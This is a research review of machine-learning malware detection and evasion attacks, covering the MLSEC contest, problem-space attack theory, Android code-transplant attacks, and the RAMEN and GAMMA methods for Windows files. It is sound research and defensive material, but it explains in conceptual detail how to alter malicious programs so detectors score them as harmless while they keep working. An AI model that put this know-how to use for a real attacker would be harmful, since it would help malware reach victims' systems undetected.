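# The Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition and research on realistic adversarial malware

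## The competition and its rule that modified malware must still work

The Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition (MLSEC) was a yearly contest that ran from 2019 to 2022. The first edition was called the Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition. In the first three editions, the organisers handed out malicious Windows programs that machine-learning detectors recognised, and contestants changed the programs until the detectors classified them as harmless. Researchers call this an evasion attack, in which someone changes an input so that an already trained classifier mislabels it.

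A modified file counted only if it still worked. Without that condition the task would be trivial, since anyone can make a malicious program look harmless by wiping out its code. A detector that passes such a file is correct, because a program that no longer runs is not a threat. According to CUJO AI (2020), the security company that hosted the second edition, the original rule required files to keep exactly the same functionality and behaviour. The research literature calls this requirement functionality preservation.

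Most earlier academic work on evasion attacks dealt with images, where the requirement is easy to meet. The announcement of the first contest, Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition*, explains that an image is still an image after a pixel is slightly altered, but altering a single byte can corrupt a program's file format or stop it from working. An attacker therefore has to choose changes that keep the program working, even if other changes would be better at evading the detector.

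### How a static detector reaches a verdict

All the malware detectors in MLSEC were static, meaning they judged a file from its contents without running it. A security product can use such a detector to stop a program before it does any damage. Anderson and Roth (2018) point out in *EMBER* that no static detector can be right about every possible program, because the general problem is undecidable. In practice, a detector estimates whether a file is malicious by turning it into numbers, called features, which a trained model combines into a score. If the score exceeds a chosen threshold, the detector reports malware.

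EMBER is a public dataset that Hyrum Anderson and Phil Roth built at the security company Endgame from 1.1 million Windows files. They released features computed from the files instead of the files, partly because copyright often prevents the sharing of harmless commercial programs. Their software uses hand-written rules to describe each file with 2,351 numbers, divided into eight groups of features. Some features describe the program's structure, such as its size, the names of its parts and the Windows functions it uses. Others need no knowledge of the file format, such as a count of how often each byte value occurs. Function names do not fit naturally into a list of fixed length, so the software hashes each name into one of 1,024 slots, and different names can land in the same slot.

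The model that Anderson and Roth trained on these lists consists of 100 decision trees. Each tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about a file's features that ends in a number, and the sum of these numbers determines the file's score. At a threshold of 0.871, on a scale from 0 to 1, the model caught about 93% of the malicious files in a test set and wrongly flagged fewer than one in a thousand harmless ones. A lower threshold, which allowed up to one false alarm per hundred harmless files, raised detection to just over 98%. An evasion attack only has to push a file's score below the threshold, so at 0.871 a malicious file whose score drops from 0.95 to 0.80 evades the detector.

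MalConv, which Edward Raff and colleagues introduced in 2017, is a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes instead of hand-made features. According to *Shallow Security* (Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues, 2019), the network first replaces each byte with eight numbers. Then 128 filters move across the file in steps of 500 bytes, each responding to particular byte patterns. Later layers combine these responses to classify the file. Anderson and Roth trained MalConv for ten days on the files behind EMBER, while the trees took three hours to train, plus twenty to compute the features. MalConv did slightly worse than the trees, detecting 92.2% of malware at the same rate of false alarms.

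These figures overstate how well both models detect malware. Anderson and Roth labelled a file malicious only if more than 40 antivirus vendors had flagged it, and they call the dataset relatively "easy" for that reason. Its successor, *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), includes 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on the scanning service VirusTotal had detected at first. The paper's decision-tree model scored 0.997 on ordinary test files, on a measure of precision and recall whose maximum is 1. The score fell to 0.57 when the harder files replaced the ordinary malware. Some of that fall comes from the smaller share of malware in the second test, but probably not most of it, because a similar model scored 0.90 on a test with an even smaller share, in which the malware came from families absent from the training data.

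### What Windows reads in a program file

Windows programs come in the Portable Executable (PE) format. A PE file begins with headers, which record details such as the type of processor the program needs and the address where execution starts. A table then lists the name, position and size of each section. The sections hold the program's code, its data, its icons and the list of functions it uses from Windows libraries. When someone starts the program, the Windows loader uses the table to map the sections into memory.

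Some bytes in a program file don't affect how Windows loads it. Sections have to start at regular intervals, so unused padding often fills the space between them. More bytes can follow the last section, in an area called the overlay. The loader also accepts any section name, though most programs use a few conventional ones. A detector may still use the padding, overlay and section names. The EMBER features count the byte values in the padding together with those in the code, and MalConv processes the overlay along with the rest of the file. *Against All Odds* (Quiring, Pirch and colleagues, 2020) calls the mismatch between what the features reflect and what Windows processes a semantic gap.

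The gap gives an attacker room for changes that will probably leave the program working, but some changes break it. MRG Effitas, a company that tests antivirus products, reports in *Machine learning evasion contest*, its account of the 2019 edition, that adding sections to certain malware files made them useless. The organisers could not assume that any class of changes was safe, so they had to test the files.

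### The contest from 2019 to 2022

In 2019 contestants received fifty malicious files and three models: the EMBER tree model, MalConv, and a version of MalConv whose weights could not be negative. This constraint was meant to prevent harmless-looking bytes from counting in a file's favour. Each file earned one point for each model it got past, for a maximum of 150. Contestants had the code and parameters of all three models and could test files on their own computers as often as they liked. Researchers call an attack under these conditions white-box.

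The organisers had lowered the models' thresholds until all three detected every one of the fifty original malware files. This also made the neural networks flag many harmless programs. When Ceschin and colleagues ran the models on the programs in a fresh Windows installation, MalConv flagged 71% of them and the non-negative version 88%, while the tree model flagged none. Nobody could sell a detector with that many false alarms, and Elastic said that none of the models was fit for production. The low thresholds did not make evasion easier, because a modified file could get past MalConv only if it looked less suspicious than most of the programs that come with Windows.

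MRG Effitas, which ran the submission site, counted about 70 registrants, 11 of whom got past at least one model. Microsoft (2020) later wrote of "dozens" of high scorers besides the several who beat all three models, which is hard to reconcile with MRG Effitas' count. William Fleshman was the first to reach 150 points, on 28 August, and a second contestant did so within hours.

The 2020 edition made the attack harder. Only the EMBER model was public. The other two came from a new defender track, in which contestants submitted their own detectors, and only their creators knew how they worked. Attackers had black-box access to these two models. They could upload a file and learn whether each model flagged it, but they saw no score. This made evasion harder, because they could not tell whether a change had moved a file closer to the threshold. Ties on points went to the contestant who had used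 the fewest queries. According to CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020), people submitted files much more slowly and cautiously as a result.

The defenders also worked under limits. According to Quiring and colleagues, who entered that track, a detector could flag at most 1% of harmless files, had to catch at least 90% of malware, and had to answer within five seconds. Without such limits, a defender could win by flagging everything. The organisers checked the two error rates on files that the defenders had never seen. Defenders submitted two valid detectors. Around 60 people registered for the contest as a whole, and five got past at least one model with a working file, fewer than the year before. The files and two of the models had changed along with the rules, so the drop cannot be attributed to black-box access alone. A team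 that entered both tracks also knew how its own detector worked, so the models were not equally hidden from everyone.

In 2021, six detectors from contestants qualified for the malware track and registrations rose to more than 120, according to CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021). The organisers also added a phishing track, where contestants altered the code of fraudulent web pages to evade a detector. Just as modified malware still had to work, the altered pages still had to look the same in a browser. Web pages are easier to alter than programs, and the organisers hoped the new track would attract people with little experience of malware.

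The fourth edition, in 2022, had no malware track. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2022* (2022) said the malware tracks "might come back in the future". The phishing track stayed, and a new face-recognition track had contestants alter photographs of ten celebrities so that a model would mistake each celebrity for another of the ten. The organisers had promised points for altered faces that looked identical to the originals in CUJO AI's *Call for Contestants to Compete in the Annual Machine Learning Security Evasion* (2022). They measured how closely each picture resembled its original but did not use that measurement in the ranking.

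MLSEC does not appear to have run again after 2022, which would make 2021 the last year of its malware track. In 2025, Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues, at the University of Cagliari and the Italian research consortium CINI, organised a separate contest on a related problem, the Robust Android Malware Detection Competition. It compared detectors on their resistance to manipulated files and to the gradual change of malware over time.

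### How the organisers checked that a file still worked

The check used a sandbox from the security company VMRay. A sandbox is an isolated machine in which a program runs while software records its behaviour. The sandbox extracted indicators of compromise from each recording. These are traces that analysts use to recognise an infection, such as the files a program creates or the network addresses it contacts. A modified file passed if it produced the same indicators as its original.

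That comparison works only if the original malware behaves the same way each time it runs. Otherwise, the organisers can't tell whether the contestant's changes caused a mismatch. For 2020 they chose malware that all three detectors flagged and that left stable indicators in the sandbox. Much malware would fail the second condition, for example because it depends on a server that has gone offline.

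The choice also narrowed the sample. Some malware stays inactive when it detects a sandbox, and a program that leaves no traces could not have entered the set. Matching indicators are also limited evidence because they cover only what the program did during one recording. A function that never ran during that recording could break unnoticed. This was a sensible compromise for a contest because VMRay's system could process every upload automatically, while a human analyst would have had to take each file apart.

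During the opening weeks in 2019, the platform rejected working files and accepted broken ones, and some contestants believed for days that they had the maximum score. The organisers at first kept the sandbox's logs to themselves, so contestants had to guess why a file had failed. SECRET (2020), a research group at the Federal University of Paraná in Brazil, submitted only files that had already passed in its own sandbox. The group points out that testing files first mattered more in 2020, when queries began to count. At the end of the 2020 contest, another bug let crashing files through.

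### Who ran the contest, and why a security company would pay for it

Hyrum Anderson, one of the creators of EMBER, proposed the contest to MRG Effitas in late October 2018, at a conference on antivirus testing. Endgame provided the models, MRG Effitas hosted the malware and built the submission site, and VMRay ran the sandbox. The partners presented the result in August 2019 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in the United States. Anderson then moved to Microsoft, which sponsored the next two editions. Zoltan Balazs, who co-founded the contest with him, moved to CUJO AI, which ran the platform. The chip maker NVIDIA joined as a sponsor in 2021.

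Endgame sold a static detector based on machine learning, so it was paying people to defeat its own kind of product. Its stated reason was that secrecy does not make a product secure, since attackers will find weaknesses anyway, and that defenders gain if the findings are public. The rules supported this aim by requiring winners to publish their methods. Endgame also argued that any single layer of protection will fail against enough effort, and that customers should have several. It had a commercial interest in that argument because it sold more than one layer, but few specialists would dispute it.

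Microsoft wanted the competition to get researchers who had attacked image classifiers to try a security problem with harder constraints, and to teach security staff how machine learning fails. When it launched the 2021 edition, Microsoft cited its own survey, in which 25 of 28 organisations lacked the right tools to secure their AI systems. VMRay's chief executive spoke of supporting academic research and helping young talent in CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2021 Calls for Researchers and Practitioners* (2021).

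The sponsors risked little, because contestants attacked open research models and one another's entries, and no sponsor offered its commercial malware detector as a target. Endgame conceded that the contest simplified the threat. Real attackers more often change a program's source code or compiler settings than edit the finished file. MLSEC contestants could do neither because they had only the finished files.

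## What makes an attack realistic: the account of Pierazzi and colleagues

In 2020 Fabio Pierazzi and colleagues published a mathematical account of evasion attacks on real objects such as programs. Researchers had already attacked detectors of malicious Windows programs, Android apps and PDF files, but each team had followed its own rules, so the attacks were hard to compare. The account sets out in general terms what such an attack must achieve, and also covers images, audio and text. The team then used it to design an attack on two Android malware detectors.

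### Why an attacker cannot work backwards from the features

Pierazzi and colleagues separate the objects an attacker can change from the numbers a classifier computes from them. The problem space is the set of possible objects, here working programs. The feature space is the set of possible vectors of these numbers. A feature mapping, written φ, turns each program z into a vector x = φ(z). The EMBER feature software is one such mapping. The detector gives the vector a score h(x). By the paper's convention, a positive score means malware and a negative score means a harmless program.

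A feature-space attack changes a program's feature vector and leaves the program itself unchanged. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ, a list of amounts to add to the features, that makes h(x + δ) negative while staying within limits Ω on the permitted changes. When the score varies smoothly with the features, the attacker can compute its gradient and move the vector in the direction in which the score falls fastest. In a problem-space attack, the attacker instead looks for a sequence of changes T that turns the program z into a runnable file T(z) for which h(φ(T(z))) is negative.

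A feature-space attack is not enough against software because φ cannot be run backwards. An attacker who chooses a vector with a harmless score cannot simply compute a program that has it, a difficulty researchers call the inverse feature-mapping problem. Image attacks largely avoid this problem because an attacker can set each pixel independently. With software, different programs can share a vector, for instance when EMBER puts two function names in the same slot, and some vectors belong to no program. If one feature records a file's size and others count how often each byte value occurs, the counts have to add up to the size, so a perturbation that alters only one of these numbers produces a vector that no file can have. There is also usually no gradient to follow, because a program either calls a function or does not.

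### The four constraints

The attacker needs both a harmless score and a usable file. Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints that changes to the file must satisfy.

**Available transformations** are the changes the attacker can make. An attacker altering an image, for example, must keep each pixel value a whole number from 0 to 255. In the team's own attack on Android apps, the attacker could add code but not remove it.

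**Preserved semantics** means that the modified program still does what the original did, the condition MLSEC enforced. No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave identically, so the paper defines equivalence relative to a set of automated tests. Two programs count as equivalent if every test gives the same result for both. Researchers can check this in practice, but the check is only as strong as the tests they choose. When Xu, Qi and Evans attacked detectors of malicious PDF files, for example, they used a sandbox to confirm that the malicious network activity still took place, so a change that broke some other behaviour could have passed.

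**Plausibility** means that the modified object looks realistic to a person who inspects it. Pierazzi and colleagues treat it as a set of manual tests, and earlier researchers had interpreted it in very different ways. Some asked developers in a survey whether altered source code looked human-written. For the PDF attack, Pierazzi and colleagues consider the file plausible if a reader program could still open it.

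**Robustness to preprocessing** means the changes survive any cleaning a defender might apply before classification. A defender could compress an image to remove stray pixels, or delete code that a program can never reach. If A is such a cleaning step, it must leave the modified object unchanged: A(T(z)) = T(z). When Erwin Quiring and colleagues attacked software that guesses who wrote source code, they left spaces and tabs alone because a defender can easily standardise them. Xu and colleagues learned after their attack that one important feature was whether a PDF contained font objects, which has nothing to do with malice. Pierazzi and colleagues regard attacks that exploit such features as weak, because these features are usually the first to change when someone improves the detector.

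### The optimisation problem and its side effects

With these constraints, the attacker's task becomes an optimisation problem. For a malware detector it reads:

minimise h(φ(T(z))) over all sequences T of available transformations, on the conditions that

- every test of behaviour gives the same result for T(z) as for z,
- every plausibility test accepts T(z), and
- every preprocessing step A leaves it unchanged, so that A(T(z)) = T(z).

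An attacker who has chosen a perturbation δ will rarely find changes to the program that produce exactly δ. Adding a function call, for example, also means adding valid inputs and importing the code the call depends on, and the detector may compute features from all of this. The modified program then has the feature vector x + δ + η, where η represents the side-effect features, which change only because the program had to satisfy the constraints.

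An invented example shows how side effects can defeat an attack. A linear detector adds up a fixed weight for each feature in a file, and a malicious file scores +3. The attacker finds a feature, common in harmless programs, with a weight of −4. Adding it brings the score to −1, so the attack succeeds in feature space. In the real file, the feature needs supporting code, whose own features add +1.5. The final score is +0.5, so the detector still catches the file.

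Side effects can also help the attacker. If the supporting code contributed −0.5, the file would end at −1.5. But the attacker cannot rely on a fixed value, because the same code can have different side effects in different programs. For example, if a detector records only whether a feature is present, adding a feature that the host program already has does not change its output.

How much side effects can harm the attack depends on how far the feature-space attack lowered the detector's score. If it reached the lowest score possible within the limits Ω, side effects can only leave the score unchanged or raise it. If it stopped just past the threshold, side effects may lower or raise the score, and a small rise is enough for the detector to catch the file again. A cautious attacker therefore aims well below the threshold, which requires more changes to the program.

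### What the theorems prove

Pierazzi and colleagues prove one necessary and one sufficient condition for a problem-space attack to exist.

The necessary condition for a real program to evade the detector is that a feature-space attack exists within the limits Ω. Suppose that a valid sequence of changes lets a program evade the detector. Each change shifts the program's vector, and the shifts together form a perturbation that also evades it. The constraints on real programs are at least as strict as the limits on vectors, so this perturbation lies within Ω and is a feature-space attack. A defender can therefore rule out attacks by showing that no permitted vector gets a harmless score, provided that Ω includes everything an attacker could really do. But finding a feature-space attack does not prove that a real file can evade the detector. The invented detector has a feature-space attack that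 reaches −1, yet the file built from it fails.

The sufficient condition requires that a feature-space attack exists and adds the strong assumption that the attacker knows how to produce every permitted perturbation exactly, through valid changes and without side effects. Together these guarantee that an attack exists, but the conclusion follows almost directly from what the theorem assumes. The assumption is reasonable for images but rarely holds for software. Attackers may still evade a detector when it fails, because they need only one way to get a harmless score, not control over every feature.

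In most attacks on malware detectors, a feature-space attack exists but the attacker cannot control the features exactly. The theorems do not settle these cases, so the attacker has to search. Some researchers make random changes to the program and keep those that lower the detector's score. Others use an approximate inverse of the feature mapping to pick changes that roughly follow the gradient. An attacker who can control only some of the features exactly can restrict the search to those.

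### The Android experiment

The team tested its attack on about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, of which 17,625 were malicious. It counted an app as malicious if at least four antivirus products on VirusTotal had flagged it and as harmless if none had. It left out apps flagged by one to three products.

The first target was DREBIN, a detector that records whether an app contains particular components, such as permissions, web addresses and screens, and adds up a learned weight for each. Sec-SVM is a version of DREBIN hardened against evasion by capping the weight of any single feature, so that an attacker has to change more features. The hardening reduced detection even without an attack. Of 5,952 malicious apps in the test set, DREBIN detected 5,330 and Sec-SVM detected 4,108.

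The attack was white-box. The team took pieces of code from harmless apps and transplanted them into malicious ones, which gave the malware features that the detector associates with harmless apps. The team used FlowDroid, a program-analysis tool, for the transplants. To estimate the side effects of each piece, the team first inserted it into a nearly empty app and recorded which features appeared. It discarded pieces that raised the detector's malware score overall. For each malicious app, an algorithm then chose the most useful remaining pieces until the predicted score was low enough.

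The team tried to satisfy the constraints by design. It placed the transplanted code behind conditions that are always false when the app runs, so the code should never execute or disturb the malware. A cleaning tool could detect and delete unreachable code, so the team built the conditions from logic puzzles that are hard to solve without running the program. For plausibility, the team relied on taking nearly all the added code from real apps. It also checked general statistics of the modified apps, and most fell within the usual range for harmless apps.

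Every modified app that the tools generated without errors evaded its target detector, either DREBIN or Sec-SVM. Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds per app and never more than about 33 minutes. The attacker had to change more features to evade Sec-SVM, but the resulting apps looked much like those that evaded DREBIN. Pierazzi and colleagues concluded that counting changed features, as Sec-SVM's creators had done, overestimates how well the defence works.

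The perfect success rate excludes failed transplants. When the attack was set to go just past the threshold, 89.5% of transplants finished without a FlowDroid error against DREBIN and 80.4% against Sec-SVM. When it was set to reach a more confident verdict, the shares fell to 85% and 73.3%. These are the attack's success rates if every failure counts against it. The team attributed the errors to bugs in a research tool rather than a flaw in the attack. That is reasonable, but errors were more common in the settings that required more changes. A defence that forces extra changes may therefore give some protection while attackers' tools are unreliable.

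The researchers also divided the apps at random into training and test sets, instead of training on older apps and testing on newer ones. They wanted to measure the attack separately from the detector's decline as apps change over time, and they argued that a random split makes evasion harder because the detector has been trained on similar malware. The result therefore does not show how the attack would fare against a detector in use, which has to classify apps newer than its training data. Their check on behaviour was weaker still, because they installed and started the modified apps on an emulator, which can show that an app is not badly damaged but not that its malicious functions still work.

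### Repeating the attack with a stricter test

Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026), in *DroidBreaker*, ran the published attack code on 100 malicious apps. It produced four modified apps against DREBIN and none against Sec-SVM. They found that the transplant tool could not insert code behind the always-false conditions in their compiled form. The four apps installed but crashed on launch because the tool had added faulty classes that Android rejected.

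Once Scano and colleagues had repaired both problems, the attack evaded the detectors every time, and all 50 apps in a random sample ran. They then ran each original and its modified version on a phone and recorded calls to Android's own functions. They counted behaviour as preserved only if the modified app called every function that the original had called. The paper gives the number of apps that passed as 32 in its table of results and 38 in its text, so either 18 or 12 of the 50 failed, even though the transplanted code never ran. Scano and colleagues think that the added conditions, which do run, sometimes kept the app from reaching calls that the original made.

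Changes in software may explain part of the gap between the two studies. Scano and colleagues found that whether the attack worked depended on the versions of several tools, and their phone ran Android 11, which was released after the 2020 paper. Their test can also fail an app for reasons unrelated to the attack. It rejected four of 50 apps made with their own method, two because of a packaging problem and two because the recording software missed some classes. Still, these doubts are too small to uphold the claim that the 2020 attack preserves behaviour by design. That claim depends on the tools inserting the code correctly and on the conditions around the code having no effect.

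Scano and colleagues also found far more side effects than the original attack's method had predicted. It predicted an average of 5 changed features against DREBIN and 13.3 against Sec-SVM, but the finished apps had 20.7 and 26.6. Most of the difference came from code that FlowDroid imported to support the transplants. The attack still succeeded despite these side effects, but they made the apps almost a quarter larger on average.

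The paper's own attack makes smaller changes and can hide existing features as well as add new ones. It evaded both detectors every time, changing an average of 1.0 features for DREBIN and 6.2 for Sec-SVM. An idealised attack on the feature vectors needed just as many changes. Of the 50 apps tested, 46 passed the behaviour check. These results are better evidence that working malware can evade these detectors than the 2020 experiment was.

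The new attack also casts doubt on part of the theory. Pierazzi and colleagues had argued that attackers generally cannot calculate side effects in advance for software. Scano and colleagues built a table of how each possible change affects each feature, and used it to calculate a gradient for changes to the app itself. For DREBIN, they could fill in the table by matching text strings, because DREBIN's features correspond to named components of an app. This may not work for detectors whose features are harder to trace back to a particular change. The inverse feature-mapping problem is therefore probably real in general but mild for DREBIN, the detector on which the 2020 paper demonstrated it.

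### The 2025 version and the dispute over two constraints

An extended version of the account appeared in a journal as Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space [Extended Version]*. Its authors include Erwin Quiring, who had entered MLSEC's defender track. They report that, in a test on 150,000 apps from 2016 and 2018, their attack again evaded a detector and its hardened version. They also study adversarial training, in which a defender trains the detector on evasive examples. Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, found that examples satisfying the problem-space constraints improve robustness only under some conditions.

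In their list of constraints, Cortellazzi and colleagues replace "robustness to preprocessing" with "absent artifacts". The 2020 paper had already used the word "artifacts" for traces that reveal, without any machine learning, that a program was modified. Its example was an attack on Windows malware detectors that inserted calls with no effect and redirected the program's table of imported functions, a trick that analysts already associate with malware. The new name seems to emphasize whether such traces exist, rather than whether the changes would survive a particular cleaning step. The old name is still used in *REPLICANT* (2026), a paper on evading and hardening malware detectors, which lists the four constraints much as the 2020 paper did.

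Scano and colleagues would not strictly require robustness to preprocessing or plausibility. They argue that it is difficult to remove unreachable code reliably, and that no machine-learning malware detector yet does so. On plausibility, they point out that fooling a detector and fooling a human analyst are different goals. They add that nobody had tested whether analysts find the 2020 attack's apps inconspicuous, and that the attack's always-false conditions are a form of obfuscation.

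Their argument is convincing for an attacker who only needs to get past an automatic detector once. It is weaker for the threat that Pierazzi and colleagues had in mind, a service that produces evasive malware in large numbers. Defenders would eventually examine some of those files, and if all the files shared a trace, a simple rule could catch the rest.

### MLSEC's rules against the four constraints

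MLSEC directly tested one of the four constraints, preserved semantics, by comparing indicators in a sandbox. This matched the paper's sense of the constraint because it defined equivalent behaviour by a test. The test was stricter than that of Pierazzi and colleagues, who checked that an app installs and starts.

The available transformations were any changes contestants could make to a finished program without its source code. Any edit that preserved the indicators could earn points, so contestants didn't have to show that a real attacker would make it.

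The malware track did not test plausibility, so a program could look absurd to an analyst and still score. The phishing track came closer to testing it, since an altered page had to look the same in a browser, where a victim would see it.

MLSEC did not test robustness to preprocessing separately either. From 2020, contestants who built detectors could have included a cleaning step, which an attack would then have had to survive to earn the point. Against the public models, a contestant could score with changes that a defender might easily strip out. According to Pierazzi and colleagues, an earlier attack on MalConv, which added bytes to the end of a Windows program, left the malicious code intact but would fail if a defender removed redundant bytes before classification.

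## Preserving a Windows program's behaviour by design or by test

An attacker can keep a modified Windows program working in two ways. One is to make only changes that should be harmless under the rules of the PE format, such as writing into parts of the file that Windows ignores. The other is to change the program more freely, run each version in a sandbox, and discard those that no longer behave like the original. MLSEC contestants could use either method, but the organisers judged every file by testing it. Luca Demetrio, Battista Biggio and their colleagues, mostly at Italian universities, have made the main case for preserving behaviour by design.

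### The case for harmless changes

In *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware* (2020), Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues object to sandboxes mainly because of the time they add. An attack may try hundreds of versions of a file before one gets past the detector. Running one version takes little time, but an attack that runs every version also has to restore the sandbox to a clean state each time. An earlier attack of this kind took almost four minutes to make 100 queries to the detector. GAMMA, the attack introduced in the paper, runs no such tests and made 1,400 queries in the same time. The paper adds that much malware detects virtual machines and delays its activity, so a test may show nothing useful.

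In *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning*, Demetrio, Biggio and Roli (2022) want developers to test their detectors automatically and on a large scale. They therefore require every change to preserve a program's function by design, and warn that a single misplaced byte will most likely corrupt the program.

This approach gives an attacker fewer ways to influence the detector, because they may change only the parts of a file that don't affect the program's behaviour. In *Adversarial EXEmples*, Demetrio, Coull and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that earlier attacks of this kind were fast but weak, and try to strengthen them by finding more places in a file that an attacker can safely alter.

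### Three families of change

**Unused areas** are parts of the file that neither Windows nor the program needs. Every PE file begins with a header for MS-DOS, the operating system that preceded Windows. Modern Windows checks this header's signature, follows its pointer to the newer header and ignores the rest. The program's code also never refers to the padding between sections, so changing that padding should not affect the program's behaviour.

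An attacker can add bytes at the end of the file, new sections, or content in gaps made by moving existing content further back. The program should behave as before because none of its code uses the additions. However, adding a section or moving content requires updating the file's record of where everything is, and a mistake there can stop the program from loading. An attacker can also add imported functions, which Windows loads at the start but the program never calls.

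Rewriting a program's code is riskier because the processor then runs different instructions, so the program keeps its function only if the rewriting is correct. An attacker can replace instructions with equivalent ones, for example subtracting a negative number instead of adding a positive one, or pack the whole program inside another.

Demetrio and Biggio's group calls changes to unused areas and added content "structural", and rewritten code "behavioural". Structural changes don't alter how a program runs, so they cannot fool a detector that watches programs run. Packing does not always fool a static detector. When Demetrio and colleagues packed 1,000 malicious and 1,000 harmless programs with a common tool, the malicious programs' scores barely changed, while the harmless ones looked more like malware. They suspect that the training data contained many packed malicious programs and few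 packed harmless ones.

### The RAMEN objective

*Adversarial EXEmples* describes these attacks with a single formula, which its authors call RAMEN. The attacker has to

minimise L(f(φ(h(z, t))), y) over the possible settings t.

The terms are easiest to read from the inside out:

- z is the original malicious program, and t is a list of settings for the change, such as the value of each added byte.
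- h applies the change, so h(z, t) is the modified program. By requirement, h produces only working programs that behave like z. (Pierazzi and colleagues used the letter h for the detector's score.)
- φ is again the feature mapping, and f turns the features into a malware score.
- y is the label "harmless", and the loss L measures how far the detector's output is from that label.

Pierazzi and colleagues listed preserved behaviour as a separate constraint. RAMEN instead builds it into h, the function that modifies the program, so the attacker can choose any permitted value of t, the parameters of the modification.

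An attacker with white-box access cannot apply the gradient directly to a file's bytes, because a network such as MalConv first maps each byte to a point in space. The gradient gives a direction in which to move the point, but most points do not correspond to any byte. Demetrio and colleagues illustrate this in two dimensions, with byte 0 at (1, 2) and byte 1 at (1, 5). The gradient moves an added byte 0 from (1, 2) to (1, 4.5), which does not correspond to a byte. The nearest point that does is byte 1's, 0.5 away, so the attack writes byte 1 into the file.

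The real file now differs slightly from the one computed from the gradient, and the detector may still catch it, so the attack repeats the two steps, starting from a real file each time. This mismatch is a mild form of the inverse feature-mapping problem, because the attacker has only 256 byte values to compare. An older method that converted the points back into bytes only at the end performed poorly in the team's experiments, partly because of this problem.

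### What small changes achieved

The team tested RAMEN on 104 malicious files collected in late 2018, 46 of them packed. The targets were MalConv, the EMBER tree model, and four versions of another neural network that reads the first 100 kilobytes of a file. The team set each detector's threshold to allow one false alarm per thousand harmless files.

With white-box access, the most effective changes enlarged the old MS-DOS header or opened a gap before the first section, altering about 2% of the bytes the networks read. Bytes added at the end had little effect on the networks that read only the first 100 kilobytes of a file, because they often fell past that limit. Opening a gap did little against MalConv when the attack followed the gradient, because the gradient there was mostly zero. The same change worked when the attack searched by trial and error, so the white-box result had understated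 MalConv's weakness.

The files that the team had optimised against the networks did not lower the tree model's detection rate. Attacking the tree model directly with 3,000 queries per file barely helped. This is probably because byte values are only a small part of what the model uses. RAMEN's experiments therefore showed that small harmless changes can defeat networks that read raw bytes, but they did not show this for the tree model that MLSEC contestants faced in 2019 and 2020.

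### GAMMA and the cost of size

GAMMA got past the tree model by adding material from harmless programs to the malware instead of searching for useful bytes one by one. It takes 75 sections from these programs and adds parts of them either at the end of the file or as new sections. A genetic algorithm sets how much of each to add. It starts with ten random combinations, keeps those with the lowest scores, mixes and slightly alters them, and repeats.

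A large enough addition will often evade a detector, but a huge file may itself attract attention. GAMMA therefore minimises the malware score plus a penalty on size. In RAMEN's notation, it minimises

f(φ(h(z, t))) + λ·C(t),

where C(t) is the number of bytes added and λ sets how much each byte counts. The score runs from 0 to 1. At λ = 10⁻⁹, adding a megabyte costs only 0.001, so size hardly matters. At 10⁻⁶ it costs 1, as much as the whole range of the score, and at 10⁻³ it costs 1,000, so size outweighs everything else.

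Demetrio and colleagues measured the trade-off on 500 malicious files. Without an attack, the tree model detected 95% of malware in a larger collection. After 500 queries per file, with the harmless material added as new sections, its detection rate depended on the penalty:

| Penalty λ | Files still detected | Average size added |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 14% | 1,227 KB |
| 10⁻⁶ | 22% | 643 KB |
| 10⁻³ | 57% | 356 KB |

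The attack also worked when the detector returned only a verdict, as in MLSEC 2020. In that setting, GAMMA rejected every detected version and tried to shrink the undetected ones. GAMMA added an average of 830 KB to the files, and after 500 queries the tree model still caught 21% of them.

To test whether the files would also evade commercial products, the team uploaded 200 of them to VirusTotal, which ran 70 antivirus engines. On average, 46.6 engines detected the original malware and 34.5 detected the modified files. Adding 50 KB of random bytes instead lowered the average to 40.8, so almost half of the fall needed no optimisation. GAMMA's additions in the main experiment were also at least seven times as large as the random ones, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of optimisation from that of size.

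A small check after MLSEC 2020 suggests the same. CUJO AI uploaded ten of the contest's original files, which 79% of engines detected on average. Adding sections of meaningless data lowered the average to 65%, and the winning team's versions lowered it to 62%. Ten files are too few for a firm comparison, but many engines evidently react to any change in a known file.

### Whether harmless changes satisfy the four constraints

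*Adversarial EXEmples* claims that RAMEN's changes meet, by design, all the constraints set out by Pierazzi and colleagues except robustness to preprocessing, which the RAMEN team chose not to enforce. It also claims that the changes need no separate term for side-effect features.

The claim is sound for available transformations, since h specifies exactly what the attacker may change. It is weaker for plausibility. The team did not ask analysts to look at the files, and an analyst could well notice a header full of optimised bytes or a gap where files normally have none. The files would count as plausible only by a lenient standard, such as the one applied to the PDF attack.

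Demetrio and colleagues leave out the constraint of robustness to preprocessing because a defender has to know about a change before removing it. This reasoning holds for a new change only until the defender discovers it. They also describe how to filter out the altered header bytes before classification and how to recognise and close the gap before the first section, so their three new changes no longer met the constraint against a defender who had read the published paper.

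The argument about side effects confuses not needing a separate term for them with not having them. RAMEN needs no such term because it computes the score from the finished file, so φ(h(z, t)) already includes any side effects. They still exist because an attacker who enlarges a header or inserts a section has to correct sizes and positions elsewhere in the file, and a detector may use those values as features. In GAMMA's own results, for example, adding a section lowered the tree model's detection rate more than adding bytes at the end, which the team attributes to the new entry in the section table. That entry is a side effect because it is there only to keep the file valid, and in this case it helped the attacker.

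The whole approach depends on preserving the program's behaviour. The RAMEN team used a Windows 10 virtual machine to develop its changes and check that they did not affect behaviour, but did not run all 104 files.

### Counting the programs that still work

Kozák, Jureček and colleagues (2023), in *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware*, tested whether changes that are supposed to preserve a program's behaviour actually do. They applied one change at a time with four tools and ran the modified programs in a sandbox. They used 100 benign programs because malware might react to the sandbox.

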